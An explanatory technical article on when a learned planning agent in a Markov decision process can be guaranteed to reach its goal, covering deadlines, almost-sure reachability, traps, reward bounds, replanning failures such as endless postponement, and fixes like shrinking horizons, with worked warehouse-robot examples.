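# Guarantees that a learned agent will reach its goal, and why randomness limits them

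## What it means to promise that an agent will reach its goal

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Warehouse carts, delivery robots and self-driving cars are examples. Many agents learn from recorded experience how the world responds to their actions, so engineers don't have to write every rule by hand. A learned agent may do its job well nearly all the time, but the people who buy, insure or regulate it often want more assurance than a good record provides. One option is a reachability guarantee, a mathematical statement that the agent will reach a particular target if certain assumptions hold.

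An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, studied a strong version of this promise. Their agent plans, meaning that it predicts where several courses of action would lead before it commits to a step. They asked under what conditions such an agent reaches a goal within the next J steps with probability one. Removing the deadline or slightly lowering the probability gives a weaker promise, which is sometimes much easier to keep.

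### States, actions and policies

These questions are usually studied using a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The action "move east" normally takes the robot one square east, but with some probability a navigation component fails and it ends up one square north instead. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the robot reached that state.

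In symbols:

- An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and the transition probabilities P, usually with a reward r(s) for each state.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. For each s and a these numbers add up to 1.
- Dynamics are deterministic if every action in every state has a single possible outcome: P(s′ | s, a) = 1 for one s′.
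- Dynamics are stochastic if some action has several possible outcomes, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state: π(s) = a.
- A run is one complete history: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on.

Policies can also depend on the whole history so far or pick actions at random. Brázdil and colleagues note that neither helps if the aim is to maximize the chance of eventually reaching a target, since some fixed rule from states to actions already does as well as possible. With a deadline, such a rule may no longer be enough, because the best action can depend on the time left. A robot with one minute left may do well to take a risky short cut that it should avoid with an hour left.

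A planning agent's policy is defined by the process it uses to choose actions, rather than written down as a table. The agent that An and colleagues describe has a learned model of the dynamics and an optimizer, which searches for the sequence of actions with the largest predicted total reward. The agent takes the first action in that sequence, observes the state it has reached, and plans again.

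Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, the only uncertainty left is how the world responds. The probability that the robot reaches the dock is then well defined as the total probability of all the runs in which it does.

Consider a warehouse robot three moves from its charging dock. Its state is its distance from the dock: 3, 2, 1 or 0, where 0 is the dock itself. At each step it can move toward the dock or wait where it is, and once it has docked it stays docked. In the deterministic version every move works, so a move from 3 always leads to 2. In the noisy version a move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was:

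P(2 | 3, move) = 0.9 and P(3 | 3, move) = 0.1,

with the same two numbers at positions 2 and 1. A failed move does no damage and does not make the next failure any more likely. The battery never runs out. The obvious policy is to move at every step until docked. Real warehouses are messier, but these two little worlds already pull apart promises that sound identical in English.

### Four readings of "the robot will reach the dock"

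Someone who says that the robot will reach the dock could mean that it does so on every possible run, however improbable. We call this sure arrival. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) gives the standard way to think about it, which is to ignore the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent who may choose any outcome with a nonzero chance. In the noisy warehouse, that opponent can make every move fail.

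A second speaker might mean that the robot docks by step J with probability one, which is the promise An and colleagues examine. Another might mean only that it eventually docks with probability one, with no time limit, which is called almost-sure reachability. An engineer with a delivery schedule probably means that the robot docks by step J with probability at least p, for some stated p such as 0.99.

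Model checkers, programs that test such statements against a mathematical model of a system, have a short notation for all four. In the model checker PRISM, F means "eventually", F<=J means "within J steps" and A means "on all paths" (PRISM manual, *The P operator* and *Non-probabilistic Properties*).

| Reading | Notation | What would break the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure arrival | `A [ F "dock" ]` | One possible run that never reaches the dock |
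| Arrival by step J with probability one | `P>=1 [ F<=J "dock" ]` | Any chance above zero of being late |
| Almost-sure reachability | `P>=1 [ F "dock" ]` | Any chance above zero of never arriving |
| Arrival by step J with probability at least p | `P>=p [ F<=J "dock" ]` | A chance of being late that exceeds 1 − p |

For an MDP, PRISM counts a P property as true only if the bound holds under every possible policy. Even the deterministic warehouse therefore fails every line of the table (for p above zero), because a robot that waits forever never docks. Gaba's definitions require only that at least one policy succeeds. Either convention is acceptable, but a claim about an actual robot should identify the policy that robot runs.

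Sometimes it also makes sense to want two of these promises at once. Gaba's paper is about finding a policy that secures a modest level of performance on every possible run and a higher level with probability one. Having a separate policy for each promise does not automatically give a single policy that achieves both.

### Probability one still allows exceptions

A fair coin tossed forever illustrates the difference between sure arrival and almost-sure reachability. An endless string of tails is logically possible, so heads is not sure to appear. But the probability of n tails in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so heads appears at some point with probability one. McIver and Morgan point out that the same holds for any bias strictly between 0 and 1.

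Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, makes the corresponding point about systems with states. If a system can loop back to its starting state, one possible run loops forever and never reaches the target. So not every run reaches the target, but the system can still reach it with probability one, because the looping run has probability zero. The noisy warehouse has such a run, in which the robot tries to move at every step but stays at position 3 forever.

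Exceptions like this need infinite time, so a deadline rules them out. Any finite stretch of a run has positive probability, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. So if even one possible run misses the deadline, the chance of missing it is above zero. Although "with probability one" is slightly weaker than "always" for eventual arrival, the two are therefore equivalent for arrival by step J in an MDP with finitely many states and actions.

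An and colleagues write that their guarantee, that the agent will reach its goal by a deadline with probability one, is impossible if the MDP is not deterministic. Their remark does not apply to almost-sure reachability, which sets no deadline and can hold despite a good deal of randomness.

A guarantee of eventual arrival can also hold when the exact probabilities are unknown. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, note that in a finite MDP the states from which an agent can arrive with probability one depend only on which transitions are possible. If the robot's moves worked seven times in ten instead of nine, the answer for eventual arrival would be the same. This breaks down when there are infinitely many states. In Katoen's example, an infinite chain reaches the target with probability one if a parameter p is at most one half, but has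 a positive probability of never reaching it if p is larger.

### Traps

A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal whatever it does. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, give the example of a robot that must push an object across a table and knocks it off the edge. The planning literature also calls a trap a "dead end". Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a state s as a dead end if P*(s) = 0, where P*(s) is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from s. Their examples are a rover on Mars and a robot in a building with staircases.

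The word "best" in that definition matters because a robot that waits forever at position 2 never docks, yet it is not in a trap, since a different policy would get it to the dock. Brázdil and colleagues use a broader term, end component, for a region in which the agent can remain forever if it keeps choosing suitable actions. They show that under any policy a run eventually settles in such a region with probability one. An agent that never arrives either can no longer reach the goal or is following a policy that keeps it in a region it could leave. Only the policy's designer can fix the second problem, and nobody can fix the first, as when the robot has fallen down the stairs.

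Neither version of the warehouse has a trap. If the path ran beside an open loading-bay edge, a failed move would sometimes tip the robot over it, and the robot would no longer be almost sure to reach its goal, however long it ran. Older planning theory often assumed that this problem didn't arise. Kolobov and colleagues explain that the classic "stochastic shortest path" model requires at least one policy that reaches the goal with probability one from every state, and that checking whether a model meets this requirement can be hard. Their theory distinguishes dead ends that a policy can avoid from those that no policy can. When unavoidable dead ends have infinite cost, as on a climb of Everest, every policy has an infinite expected cost. They propose maximizing the probability of success first, then comparing costs only among the policies that achieve that maximum.

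Some papers define "trap" differently. *TW-CRL* treats the last state of every failed run as a trap. This assumption is convenient for training a reward function, but it is wrong for a robot that was one move from the dock when time ran out. In learning theory, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret, the shortfall in expected utility against the best policy, must grow at least in proportion to time. This definition doesn't require a goal. When the claim is that an agent will reach its goal, the relevant test for a trap is whether any policy could still reach the goal from that state.

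### Why the readings get confused

A promise that an agent will reach its goal is ambiguous partly because "will reach" specifies neither a deadline nor a probability. Experimental reports often do include a deadline, but they put it in the definition of success. *FAR* (2026), for example, tests a robot arm on three manipulation tasks and counts an episode as a success if the arm completes the task within three attempts. The success rate therefore estimates how likely the arm is to finish within that limit. Quoting the rate without the limit turns it into a claim about how often the arm eventually succeeds, which the experiment did not test.

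In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes across their real-robot tasks and describe this as 100% reliability. The record is impressive, but a run of successes, however long, cannot show that the probability of failure is exactly zero. Unsuccessful episodes in their setup end by timeout or an early safety stop, so a time limit is again part of the measure. They also report that the success rate was about 90% when the surroundings or the dynamics changed and the robot was not retrained. The claim that best fits this evidence is that the robot will reach its goal by a deadline with probability at least p, under conditions like those of the test. The user may also care about more than arrival. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a high success rate does not establish that the robot respected every constraint on a particular run.

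Theoretical papers have their own version of the problem, because "with probability one" can describe something other than reaching the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, with probability one, their learning algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. This guarantee is about learning, and even the best available policy may often fail to reach the goal. In a small MDP that Brázdil and colleagues use as an illustration, no policy reaches the target with probability above 0.5, so an agent certain to learn the best policy would still fail at least half the time.

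A guarantee proved for a model may not hold for the real machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on systems that join software to physical equipment and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They separate an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for the real system in its real environment. Carrying a result from the model to the real system depends on the assumptions, which they say researchers rarely state in a precise, testable form. A proof about the deterministic warehouse is valid for that model, but it doesn't apply to a real robot whose wheels slip one time in ten.

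An and colleagues state the deadline and the probability explicitly, and their guarantee depends on four assumptions. The world must be deterministic. The learned model must be accurate enough that the rewards it predicts match the real ones. The optimizer must search all the plans open to the agent, and the reward at the goal must be high enough that some plan that reaches it earns more than every plan that does not. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot may still dock on time, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

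## The guarantee for a planning agent in a deterministic world

An and colleagues presented their short, purely mathematical paper as a poster in the 2024 Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Most of the argument is sound, but the proofs cover only the agent's initial plan, and the agent replans at every step. An agent can therefore satisfy every condition in the paper and still never reach its goal.

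### How the agent chooses an action

The agent trains its model on records of past states, actions and results. During planning, the optimizer proposes sequences of H actions, where H is the planning horizon. The model predicts the states each sequence would lead to, and the optimizer adds up their rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

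The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. If γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces its value by 10%.

Engineers call this model predictive control, or receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves one step further away each time the agent replans. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) ran a planner of this kind on two robot arms in different laboratories. At every time step, the planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026) searches for the H actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal, rather than those with the highest total reward. Its optimizer is the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of plans, keeps the best few, and samples the next batch near those. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the same method with 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, and warns that it may not find the best plan.

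### What the guarantee assumes

Call the starting state s₀ and the goal state g. Besides a deterministic world, An and colleagues assume the following:

- The model predicts rewards correctly: r(P̂(s, a)) = r(P(s, a)) for every state s and action a, where P̂ is the learned model and P is the real world.
- The optimizer's search is complete and involves no randomness, so it always finds the path with the largest total reward.
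- No reward is negative. They adopt this one for simplicity.

The paper doesn't specify how the planning horizon H relates to the deadline J, but the argument works most naturally if they are equal. If H is longer than J, the best plan might reach the goal only after the deadline. If H is shorter, every plan may end before reaching the goal.

A planner with a perfect model can still fail often if its horizon is too short. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. They replaced its learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was correct. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty. The planner scored plans by distance to the target, but a good route sometimes has to move away from the target first, for example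 to position the gripper before grasping.

### Reaching the goal and preferring it

The guarantee needs the goal to be within reach. An and colleagues define the forward reachable set R(s₀, J) as all the states that the agent can get to in at most J steps, and require that

g ∈ R(s₀, J).

When the warehouse robot is three moves from its dock, the distances from the dock it can reach within two steps are R(3, 2) = {3, 2, 1}, so no planner could dock it in that time. With J = 3 steps, the set includes the dock.

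The agent must also prefer the goal, which requires that

Σ γ^t r(s_t) along some path through g > Σ γ^t r(s_t) along every path from s₀ that misses g.

Here t counts steps from the start, so both sums include the reward of the starting state, which all the paths share. This shifts and rescales the optimizer's totals but does not change their ranking. (The paper's formula has a union sign where it needs an intersection, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.)

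Their Lemma 1 is that the probability of reaching the goal in time is below one if this reward condition fails. The proof considers a path that misses the goal and earns at least as much as any path through it. If it earns strictly more, the optimizer will not choose a path through the goal. They assume that the optimizer breaks ties at random, so if the rewards are equal, it has some chance of picking a path that misses the goal.

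They also state that the two conditions are sufficient when the agent is deterministic and its search is complete. The best plan then passes through the goal, so they conclude that the agent will reach it.

### How large the reward must be

Designers often set the goal's reward to some arbitrary large number, and An and colleagues give 9999 as an example. They point out that this goes wrong if another state has a similarly large reward. Instead they propose a bound:

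γ^J r(g) > Σ γ^t r(s_t) for every path that misses g.

The left side is the least that the goal reward can add to a plan that reaches the goal on time, because the reward is discounted most when the agent arrives at the deadline. No other reward along the way is negative, so the whole plan earns at least this much. If this amount exceeds the total reward for every path that misses the goal, the reward condition holds.

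Suppose that no other state pays more than 1. A path that misses the goal then earns at most 1 + γ + … + γ^J, so it is enough that

r(g) > (1 + γ + … + γ^J) / γ^J.

With γ = 0.9 and J = 5, the numerator of this fraction is about 4.69 and the denominator about 0.59, so the reward for reaching the goal must be more than about 7.9. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Deadline | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
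| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J = 5 | 6 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| J = 100 | 101 | 174 | about 376,000 |

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9999 satisfies the bound for deadlines up to 65 steps but is far too small for a deadline of 100. Discounted over 100 steps, it is worth only about 0.27 to the planner, less than a reward of 1 on the next step.

An agent with a goal reward of 9999 may still succeed, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The bound covers the worst case, in which the route to the goal gives no reward along the way, the agent arrives only at the deadline, and some other path gives the maximum reward throughout. If the designer knows that the goal is only five steps away, the relevant discount is 0.9⁵ even when the deadline is 100, and a goal reward of 17 is enough to satisfy the reward condition.

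*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) had already made the goal worth more than any alternative, by bounding the ratio between the reward at the goal and the rewards at intermediate states. Its agent computes long-run values for the states by repeated updates and follows those values, rather than planning over a short moving horizon. The proof shows that this agent takes a shortest path to the goal.

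### Several goals in order of preference

In Lemma 2, An and colleagues extend their result to ranked goals, such as a robot's preferred dock and its backup. The reward for the least preferred goal must satisfy the bound above, so that reaching any goal is better than reaching none. The reward for each better goal must be large enough that reaching it once, at the deadline, is worth more than collecting a lesser goal's reward at every step. The proof makes these two comparisons in turn.

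The formula in the paper is too weak for this argument when γ is below 1. It requires

γ^J r(better) > Σ γ^J r(lesser), summed over J steps.

The same discount appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition only requires the better goal's reward to be more than J times the lesser goal's. Suppose γ = 0.9 and J = 5, and the lesser goal gives a reward of 10 and the better one 51, which meets the condition. If the better goal is five steps away along a route with no rewards, it is worth about 30 to the planner. If the lesser goal is one step away and the agent can stay there, it is worth about 37 over the same five steps, so the agent goes to the lesser goal. Discounting each reward on the right by its own step, γ^k for step k, fixes this and raises the required ratio from 5 to about 6.9.

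With the corrected formula, three ranked goals could have rewards of 8, 56 and 389 when J = 5. When J = 100, the lowest reward must be about 376,000 and the next about 140 billion. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives a ranking scheme that doesn't depend on the deadline. It divides the states into tiers and makes every reward zero or negative. Each tier below the goal is penalized more than 1/(1 − γ) times as heavily as the one above it. At γ = 0.9, the goal could have a reward of zero and the tiers below it penalties of 1, 11 and 121. The scheme also works when outcomes are random. It guarantees that no other policy can do at least as well as the agent's at every point in time, both at reaching the goal early and at staying out of bad states, and better at some point, but the agent may still fail to reach the goal.

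### An agent that always plans to arrive

The sufficiency claim relies on the agent following its first plan, or at least ending up where that plan would have taken it. A small example, which is ours and not the paper's, shows that the agent may do neither.

A robot stands in a cell that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays. Reaching the goal in the next cell gives a reward of 10 once and ends the task, which matches the paper's description of a single goal where the agent stops on arrival. The world is deterministic, the model is perfect, and the optimizer checks every plan. The deadline and the planning horizon are both 5, and the horizon never shortens.

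| Plan | Total with γ = 1, goal pays 10 | Total with γ = 0.9, goal pays 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the goal now | 10 | 9 |
| Stay 1 step, then go | 11 | 9.10 |
| Stay 2 steps, then go | 12 | 9.19 |
| Stay 3 steps, then go | 13 | 9.27 |
| Stay 4 steps, then go | 14 | 9.34 |
| Stay all 5 steps | 5 | 4.10 |

The goal is within reach, and the best path through it earns far more than the only path that misses it. The goal's reward also exceeds the bound in both columns, which is 6 with γ = 1 and about 7.9 with γ = 0.9, so all the conditions hold. The best plan is to stay for four steps and then go, so the robot stays. One step later, it is in the same cell with a new five-step horizon, and it makes the same plan again. It therefore never reaches the goal, even though every plan it makes ends there.

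With γ = 1, a larger goal reward doesn't help. Even if it were 9999, staying four steps first would still earn 4 more than going at once. With γ = 0.9, a plan that stays k steps and then goes to a goal worth G earns 10 + 0.9^k (G − 10), so waiting earns more than going at once if G is below 10 and less if G is above 10. Zhou and colleagues set the same threshold for a goal when ordinary states give a reward of 1, because an agent wandering among such states forever would collect 10. A goal worth between 7.9 and 10 satisfies the reward bound for J = 5 but leaves the robot in its cell.

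An and colleagues give the overall objective as the sum of all future rewards. By that measure, the robot is right to stay in a rewarding cell, because staying forever collects an unlimited amount. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) makes the general point that a policy that maximizes total reward will avoid ending a task if every step before the end gives a positive reward. The planner keeps producing plans that end at the goal because its short horizon leaves out the endless rewards from staying.

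Replanning also undermines Lemma 1, in the opposite direction. Suppose that γ = 1, J = H = 2, and the robot's only move is into a corridor that gives no reward. From the corridor it can enter a goal that gives a reward of 3 at every step, or a side bay that gives 4 once and leads nowhere. The best two-step plan at the start ends in the bay, since 4 is more than 3, so the reward condition fails. But once the robot is in the corridor, two steps at the goal would give 6 and the bay would still give 4, so it goes to the goal. It arrives on time, although the lemma implies that its arrival cannot be certain. Lemma 1 holds for an agent that carries out its first plan in full, but not for the replanning agent that the paper describes.

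Theorists knew about endless postponement long before this paper. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent that looks two steps ahead and can either collect a reward now or wait for a slightly larger one. At every step it plans to collect on the next, then postpones again, so it never earns anything. They call this behavior time-inconsistent and note that it seems to rarely cause serious trouble in game-playing programs, probably because few strategic games have rewards structured this way. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reproduced the pattern in simulation with a different discount rule. Its agent kept taking a small immediate reward while planning at every step to leave for a better one.

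It also happens in planners for robot tasks. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a controller to plan five blocks of actions toward a goal, and tested it on pushing a T-shaped object into place in simulation. It succeeded in 88% of 50 episodes when it carried out each plan in full, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Replanning more often should not make a controller worse, so they suspected a bug and ruled out six other explanations first. In one test, they gave the controller more time by raising the limit from 50 actions to 200, but it still succeeded in only 50% of episodes.

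They called the cause "horizon-reset procrastination". During training, the final objective mostly depended on how close the plan came to the goal by its last block, so the controller learned to arrive in that block and no earlier. Each time it replanned, the last block moved further into the future. This differs slightly from the cell that rewarded waiting, because here training gave no reward for waiting, only too little incentive to arrive sooner. When they trained the controller to arrive as early as the recorded data showed was possible, success with constant replanning rose to 94%.

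### Making the agent arrive

The most direct fix is to shorten the planning horizon by one step after each action. The agent plans five steps ahead, then four, then three, so the deadline stays fixed. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this a shrinking horizon and treats it as a different control problem from one with a receding horizon. With a shrinking horizon, the robot in the cell stays for four steps. With one step left, it can earn 10 by going or 1 by staying, so it goes.

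The repair works in general if H starts at J and the reward condition holds. Because the world is deterministic, the agent's first action takes it exactly where its plan predicted. The remaining actions are still the best available, because a better continuation would have made a better plan. The agent may switch to an equally good continuation, but the path it completes still earns the maximum. No path that misses the goal earns that much, so the agent must pass through the goal by step J. The argument also holds with discounting by a constant factor per step, since this scales all the continuations equally. Lattimore and Hutter likewise prove that an agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent. The drawback is that the robot may use all the time it has, as it does here by arriving on the fifth step of five.

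Another fix is to reward the agent at every step it spends at the goal, not only when it arrives. If the robot collects 10 at each of those steps, going now earns 50 over five steps and waiting one step earns 41, so it goes at once. This works even though the horizon never shortens. Suppose that H = J and the goal's reward per step exceeds the bound in the first table. An agent that arrives later than it could then loses at least one step of the goal's reward, which is more than everything it could collect elsewhere during the plan. The best plan is therefore always a shortest route, and each new plan starts one step closer to the goal.

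A designer could also give the agent a negative reward for every step outside the goal. If the cell gives a reward of -1 per step instead of 1, each step of waiting lowers the total, so the robot leaves immediately. The paper's assumption that no reward is negative rules out this common design.

A planner can also force progress without relying on the size of the rewards. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) presents a planner for robots that collect changing rewards while carrying out a mission, such as visiting survey sites repeatedly without entering unsafe areas. Each new plan must end closer to the mission's next target than the previous plan did. Once a plan includes the target, the next plan must reach it one step sooner. In the paying cell, this rule would make the robot arrive on the fifth step, just as a countdown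 would. The paper proves that the robot completes its mission whenever some path would complete it, whatever the rewards are. However, the planner needs a complete map of the possible moves to compute the distance from every state to the target.

These arguments all rely on each action leading where the model predicted. *On shrinking horizon move-blocking predictive control* (2018) first proves arrival by a deadline while ignoring differences between the model and the real machine, and needs modified versions of its controller to handle disturbances. If the countdown leaves the robot one step to reach the dock and that move fails, the robot misses its deadline. An and colleagues consider the guarantee impossible once moves can fail at random.

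## What randomness takes away and what it leaves

In the noisy warehouse, randomness prevents the agent from arriving by a deadline with probability one. An and colleagues say this of randomness in general, but in some settings no random outcome can make an agent late.

### When a deadline survives randomness

In a finite MDP under a fixed policy, every possible path of J steps has positive probability, so the agent reaches the goal by step J with probability one if and only if every such path reaches it by then.

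In the noisy warehouse, a deadline of three steps leaves no room for a failed move, so the possibility of a single failure breaks the guarantee. A deadline of J steps leaves room for J − 3 failures, but the robot might fail J − 2 times. Since failures can repeat without limit, the robot can't be guaranteed to meet any deadline.

Three other examples with stochastic dynamics contradict An and colleagues' remark. In the first, the floor is slippery, so a move takes the robot one position closer with probability 0.9 and two positions closer with probability 0.1, and the dock stops it from overshooting. The robot always docks by step 3. In the second, a move fails one time in ten, as before, but the robot then resets its wheels so that the next move always works. (The state must now record whether the last move failed.) The robot can fail at most once per position, so it docks by step 6 with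 probability one, although its chance of docking by step 3 is only 0.729. In the third, the only random outcome is in a part of the warehouse that the robot never visits, so it doesn't delay the robot.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives a more realistic example, in which a commuter must always reach work within 60 minutes. Cycling takes 45 minutes. Driving is the fastest option on average, at 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic, which happens one day in ten. The trip by train takes 37 minutes if the train comes at once, which has probability 0.9. After a delay, the commuter can wait another three minutes, with the same probability that a train comes, and can repeat this after each further delay. Waiting as long as necessary gives a 99% chance of arriving within 40 minutes, but it has no worst-case limit because the delays could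 go on forever. Among policies that always meet the deadline, the fastest on average is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This policy takes about 37.34 minutes on average and at most 58.

Waiting indefinitely would average about 37.33 minutes, so the guarantee adds less than a second a day to the commuter's average time. The commuter can have this guarantee because cycling has only one possible outcome.

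To find out whether any policy can meet a deadline, Randour and colleagues replace chance with an opponent who always picks the worst possible outcome. If every action takes one step, let W(s) be the smallest number of steps within which the agent can be certain to arrive from state s. Then W is zero at the goal, and elsewhere

W(s) = 1 + min over actions a of [ max over possible next states s′ of W(s′) ].

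The calculation starts with W infinite everywhere except at the goal and applies this rule until W stops changing. On the slippery floor it gives W(1) = 1, W(2) = 2 and W(3) = 3. In the noisy warehouse W(1) stays infinite, because a failed move from position 1 leads back to position 1 and the opponent can choose that outcome every time. There is a policy that reaches the goal by step J with probability one if and only if W at the starting state is at most J.

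de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, prove that whenever an agent can be sure of reaching its goal in a finite world, it can be sure of doing so within as many steps as there are states, so there is no need to try longer deadlines. A policy that picks its action from the current state alone cannot guarantee arrival if it might revisit a state on the way, because it might then repeat the same loop forever. So in a finite MDP, a policy for sure arrival exists exactly when some policy meets some deadline with probability one.

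### Strong, strong cyclic and weak plans

Researchers in automated planning distinguished these cases more than twenty years ago, mostly using models that list each action's possible outcomes without their probabilities. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) describes three kinds of plan. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan always reaches it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may repeat steps, but it can always still finish, and it finishes only at the goal.

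| Plan | Condition | Probability of arrival | Warehouse example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | At least one possible path reaches the goal | Above zero | Noisy moves beside an open stairwell |
| Strong cyclic | The goal remains reachable from every state the agent might enter | One eventually, but perhaps not by any deadline | Noisy moves, no stairwell |
| Strong | Every possible path reaches the goal | One by some deadline | Slippery floor |

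Every strong plan also meets the strong cyclic condition, and every strong cyclic plan meets the weak one. The lecture slides *Principles of AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) illustrate the difference between strong and strong cyclic plans with two tasks: breaking a coconut by hitting it, where each blow may fail, and building a house of cards, which may collapse at any step. Neither task has a strong plan, because no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough, but both have strong cyclic plans.

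A strong plan works even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. A strong cyclic plan needs a fairness assumption, because an opponent could otherwise keep the coconut intact forever. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes this as the difference between "adversarial" and "fair" actions. In a common version of fairness, an agent that tries an action in the same state infinitely often sees each of the action's possible outcomes infinitely often.

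Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare this assumption with ordinary probability. If the goal is only to arrive eventually, the same plans succeed under both, so a strong cyclic plan is a plan that arrives with probability one. If the goal involves patterns over time, a plan may succeed under one assumption but not the other. For example, a robot might start each trip in the middle of a corridor and end up at the left or right end. If it alternated between the ends, both outcomes would occur infinitely often and the run would count as fair, but the robot would never go left twice in a row. If the outcomes were random, it would eventually do so with probability one. Aminof and colleagues found that the two assumptions had been confused in several published planning algorithms.

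Either assumption can fail for a real robot. If a box is blocking the dock, the tenth attempt fails for the same reason as the first, so a model that treats the attempts as independent is wrong. A correct model needs a separate state for "box in the way", and that state is a trap if nobody ever moves the box.

### The odds at the dock

The robot in the noisy warehouse is late at step J if at most two of its first J moves would have worked. The chance of this is

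P(late) = 0.1^J + J × 0.9 × 0.1^(J−1) + ½J(J − 1) × 0.9² × 0.1^(J−2).

The terms cover zero, one and two working moves.

| Deadline | Chance of docking in time | Chance of being late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.729 | 271 in 1,000 |
| 4 steps | 0.948 | 52 in 1,000 |
| 5 steps | 0.991 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 6 steps | 0.9987 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 0.9999996 | about 4 in 10 million |
| 20 steps | above 0.999999999999999 | about 1.6 in 10 quadrillion |

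For every deadline, the chance that the robot is late is above zero, but this chance shrinks toward zero as J grows, so the robot eventually docks with probability one.

Because of randomness, the probability that this robot reaches its goal by step 10 is 0.9999996 rather than one. An engineer would probably find that number more useful than a guarantee that the robot will eventually get there.

### Why eventual arrival has probability one

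The formula above works only for this warehouse. A more general proof divides time into blocks, here three steps long. Wherever the robot starts a block, three working moves in a row are enough to dock it, and these have probability 0.729. So its chance of not docking in a block is at most 0.271, whatever happened in earlier blocks. Its chance of not docking in k blocks is at most 0.271^k, about 0.0015 for five blocks and 2 in a million for ten. The true chances are much smaller, because this argument ignores any progress the robot makes in a block where it doesn't dock.

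Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, give the general version. Suppose that an MDP has n states and that, under a fixed policy, a possible path leads from every state to the goal. The shortest such path never visits a state twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps. If q is the smallest transition probability above zero, the agent follows that path with probability at least q^(n−1). Hence

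P(not arrived after k blocks of n − 1 steps) ≤ (1 − q^(n−1))^k,

and the right side goes to zero as k grows.

The proof uses the probabilities only through q, and it works for any positive q. A finite MDP has finitely many transition probabilities, so the smallest positive one always exists. Under a fixed policy, the agent therefore eventually reaches the goal with probability one exactly when every state it might enter has a possible path to the goal. A computer can check this by searching a graph of the possible transitions. When the agent may choose its policy, Palasamudram and colleagues note that graph algorithms can efficiently find all the states from which some policy reaches the goal with probability one.

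The exact probabilities do affect how long the agent takes. If the robot's moves worked only once in a hundred attempts, it would need 300 steps on average instead of 3.3.

In a finite MDP, an agent that can reach its goal with probability as close to one as it likes can also reach it with probability one, as de Alfaro and colleagues note. This can fail when a second player acts at the same moment. In their example, a player hides behind a hill from an opponent with a single snowball. Each round, the player either hides or runs for home while the opponent either throws or waits. A player who runs with a small probability p each round gets home without being hit with probability at least 1 − p against any opponent, but no strategy guarantees this with probability one. A robot that shares space with people who are trying to obstruct it could face such a problem, which an MDP cannot represent.

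### Scores that prove arrival

To prove that an ordinary program stops, a programmer can look for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, describe the ranking supermartingale as the natural extension of this idea to random programs. It is a score V, with one value for each state, that satisfies two conditions:

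- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- For every state s outside the goal, the average of V at the next state is at most V(s) − ε, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

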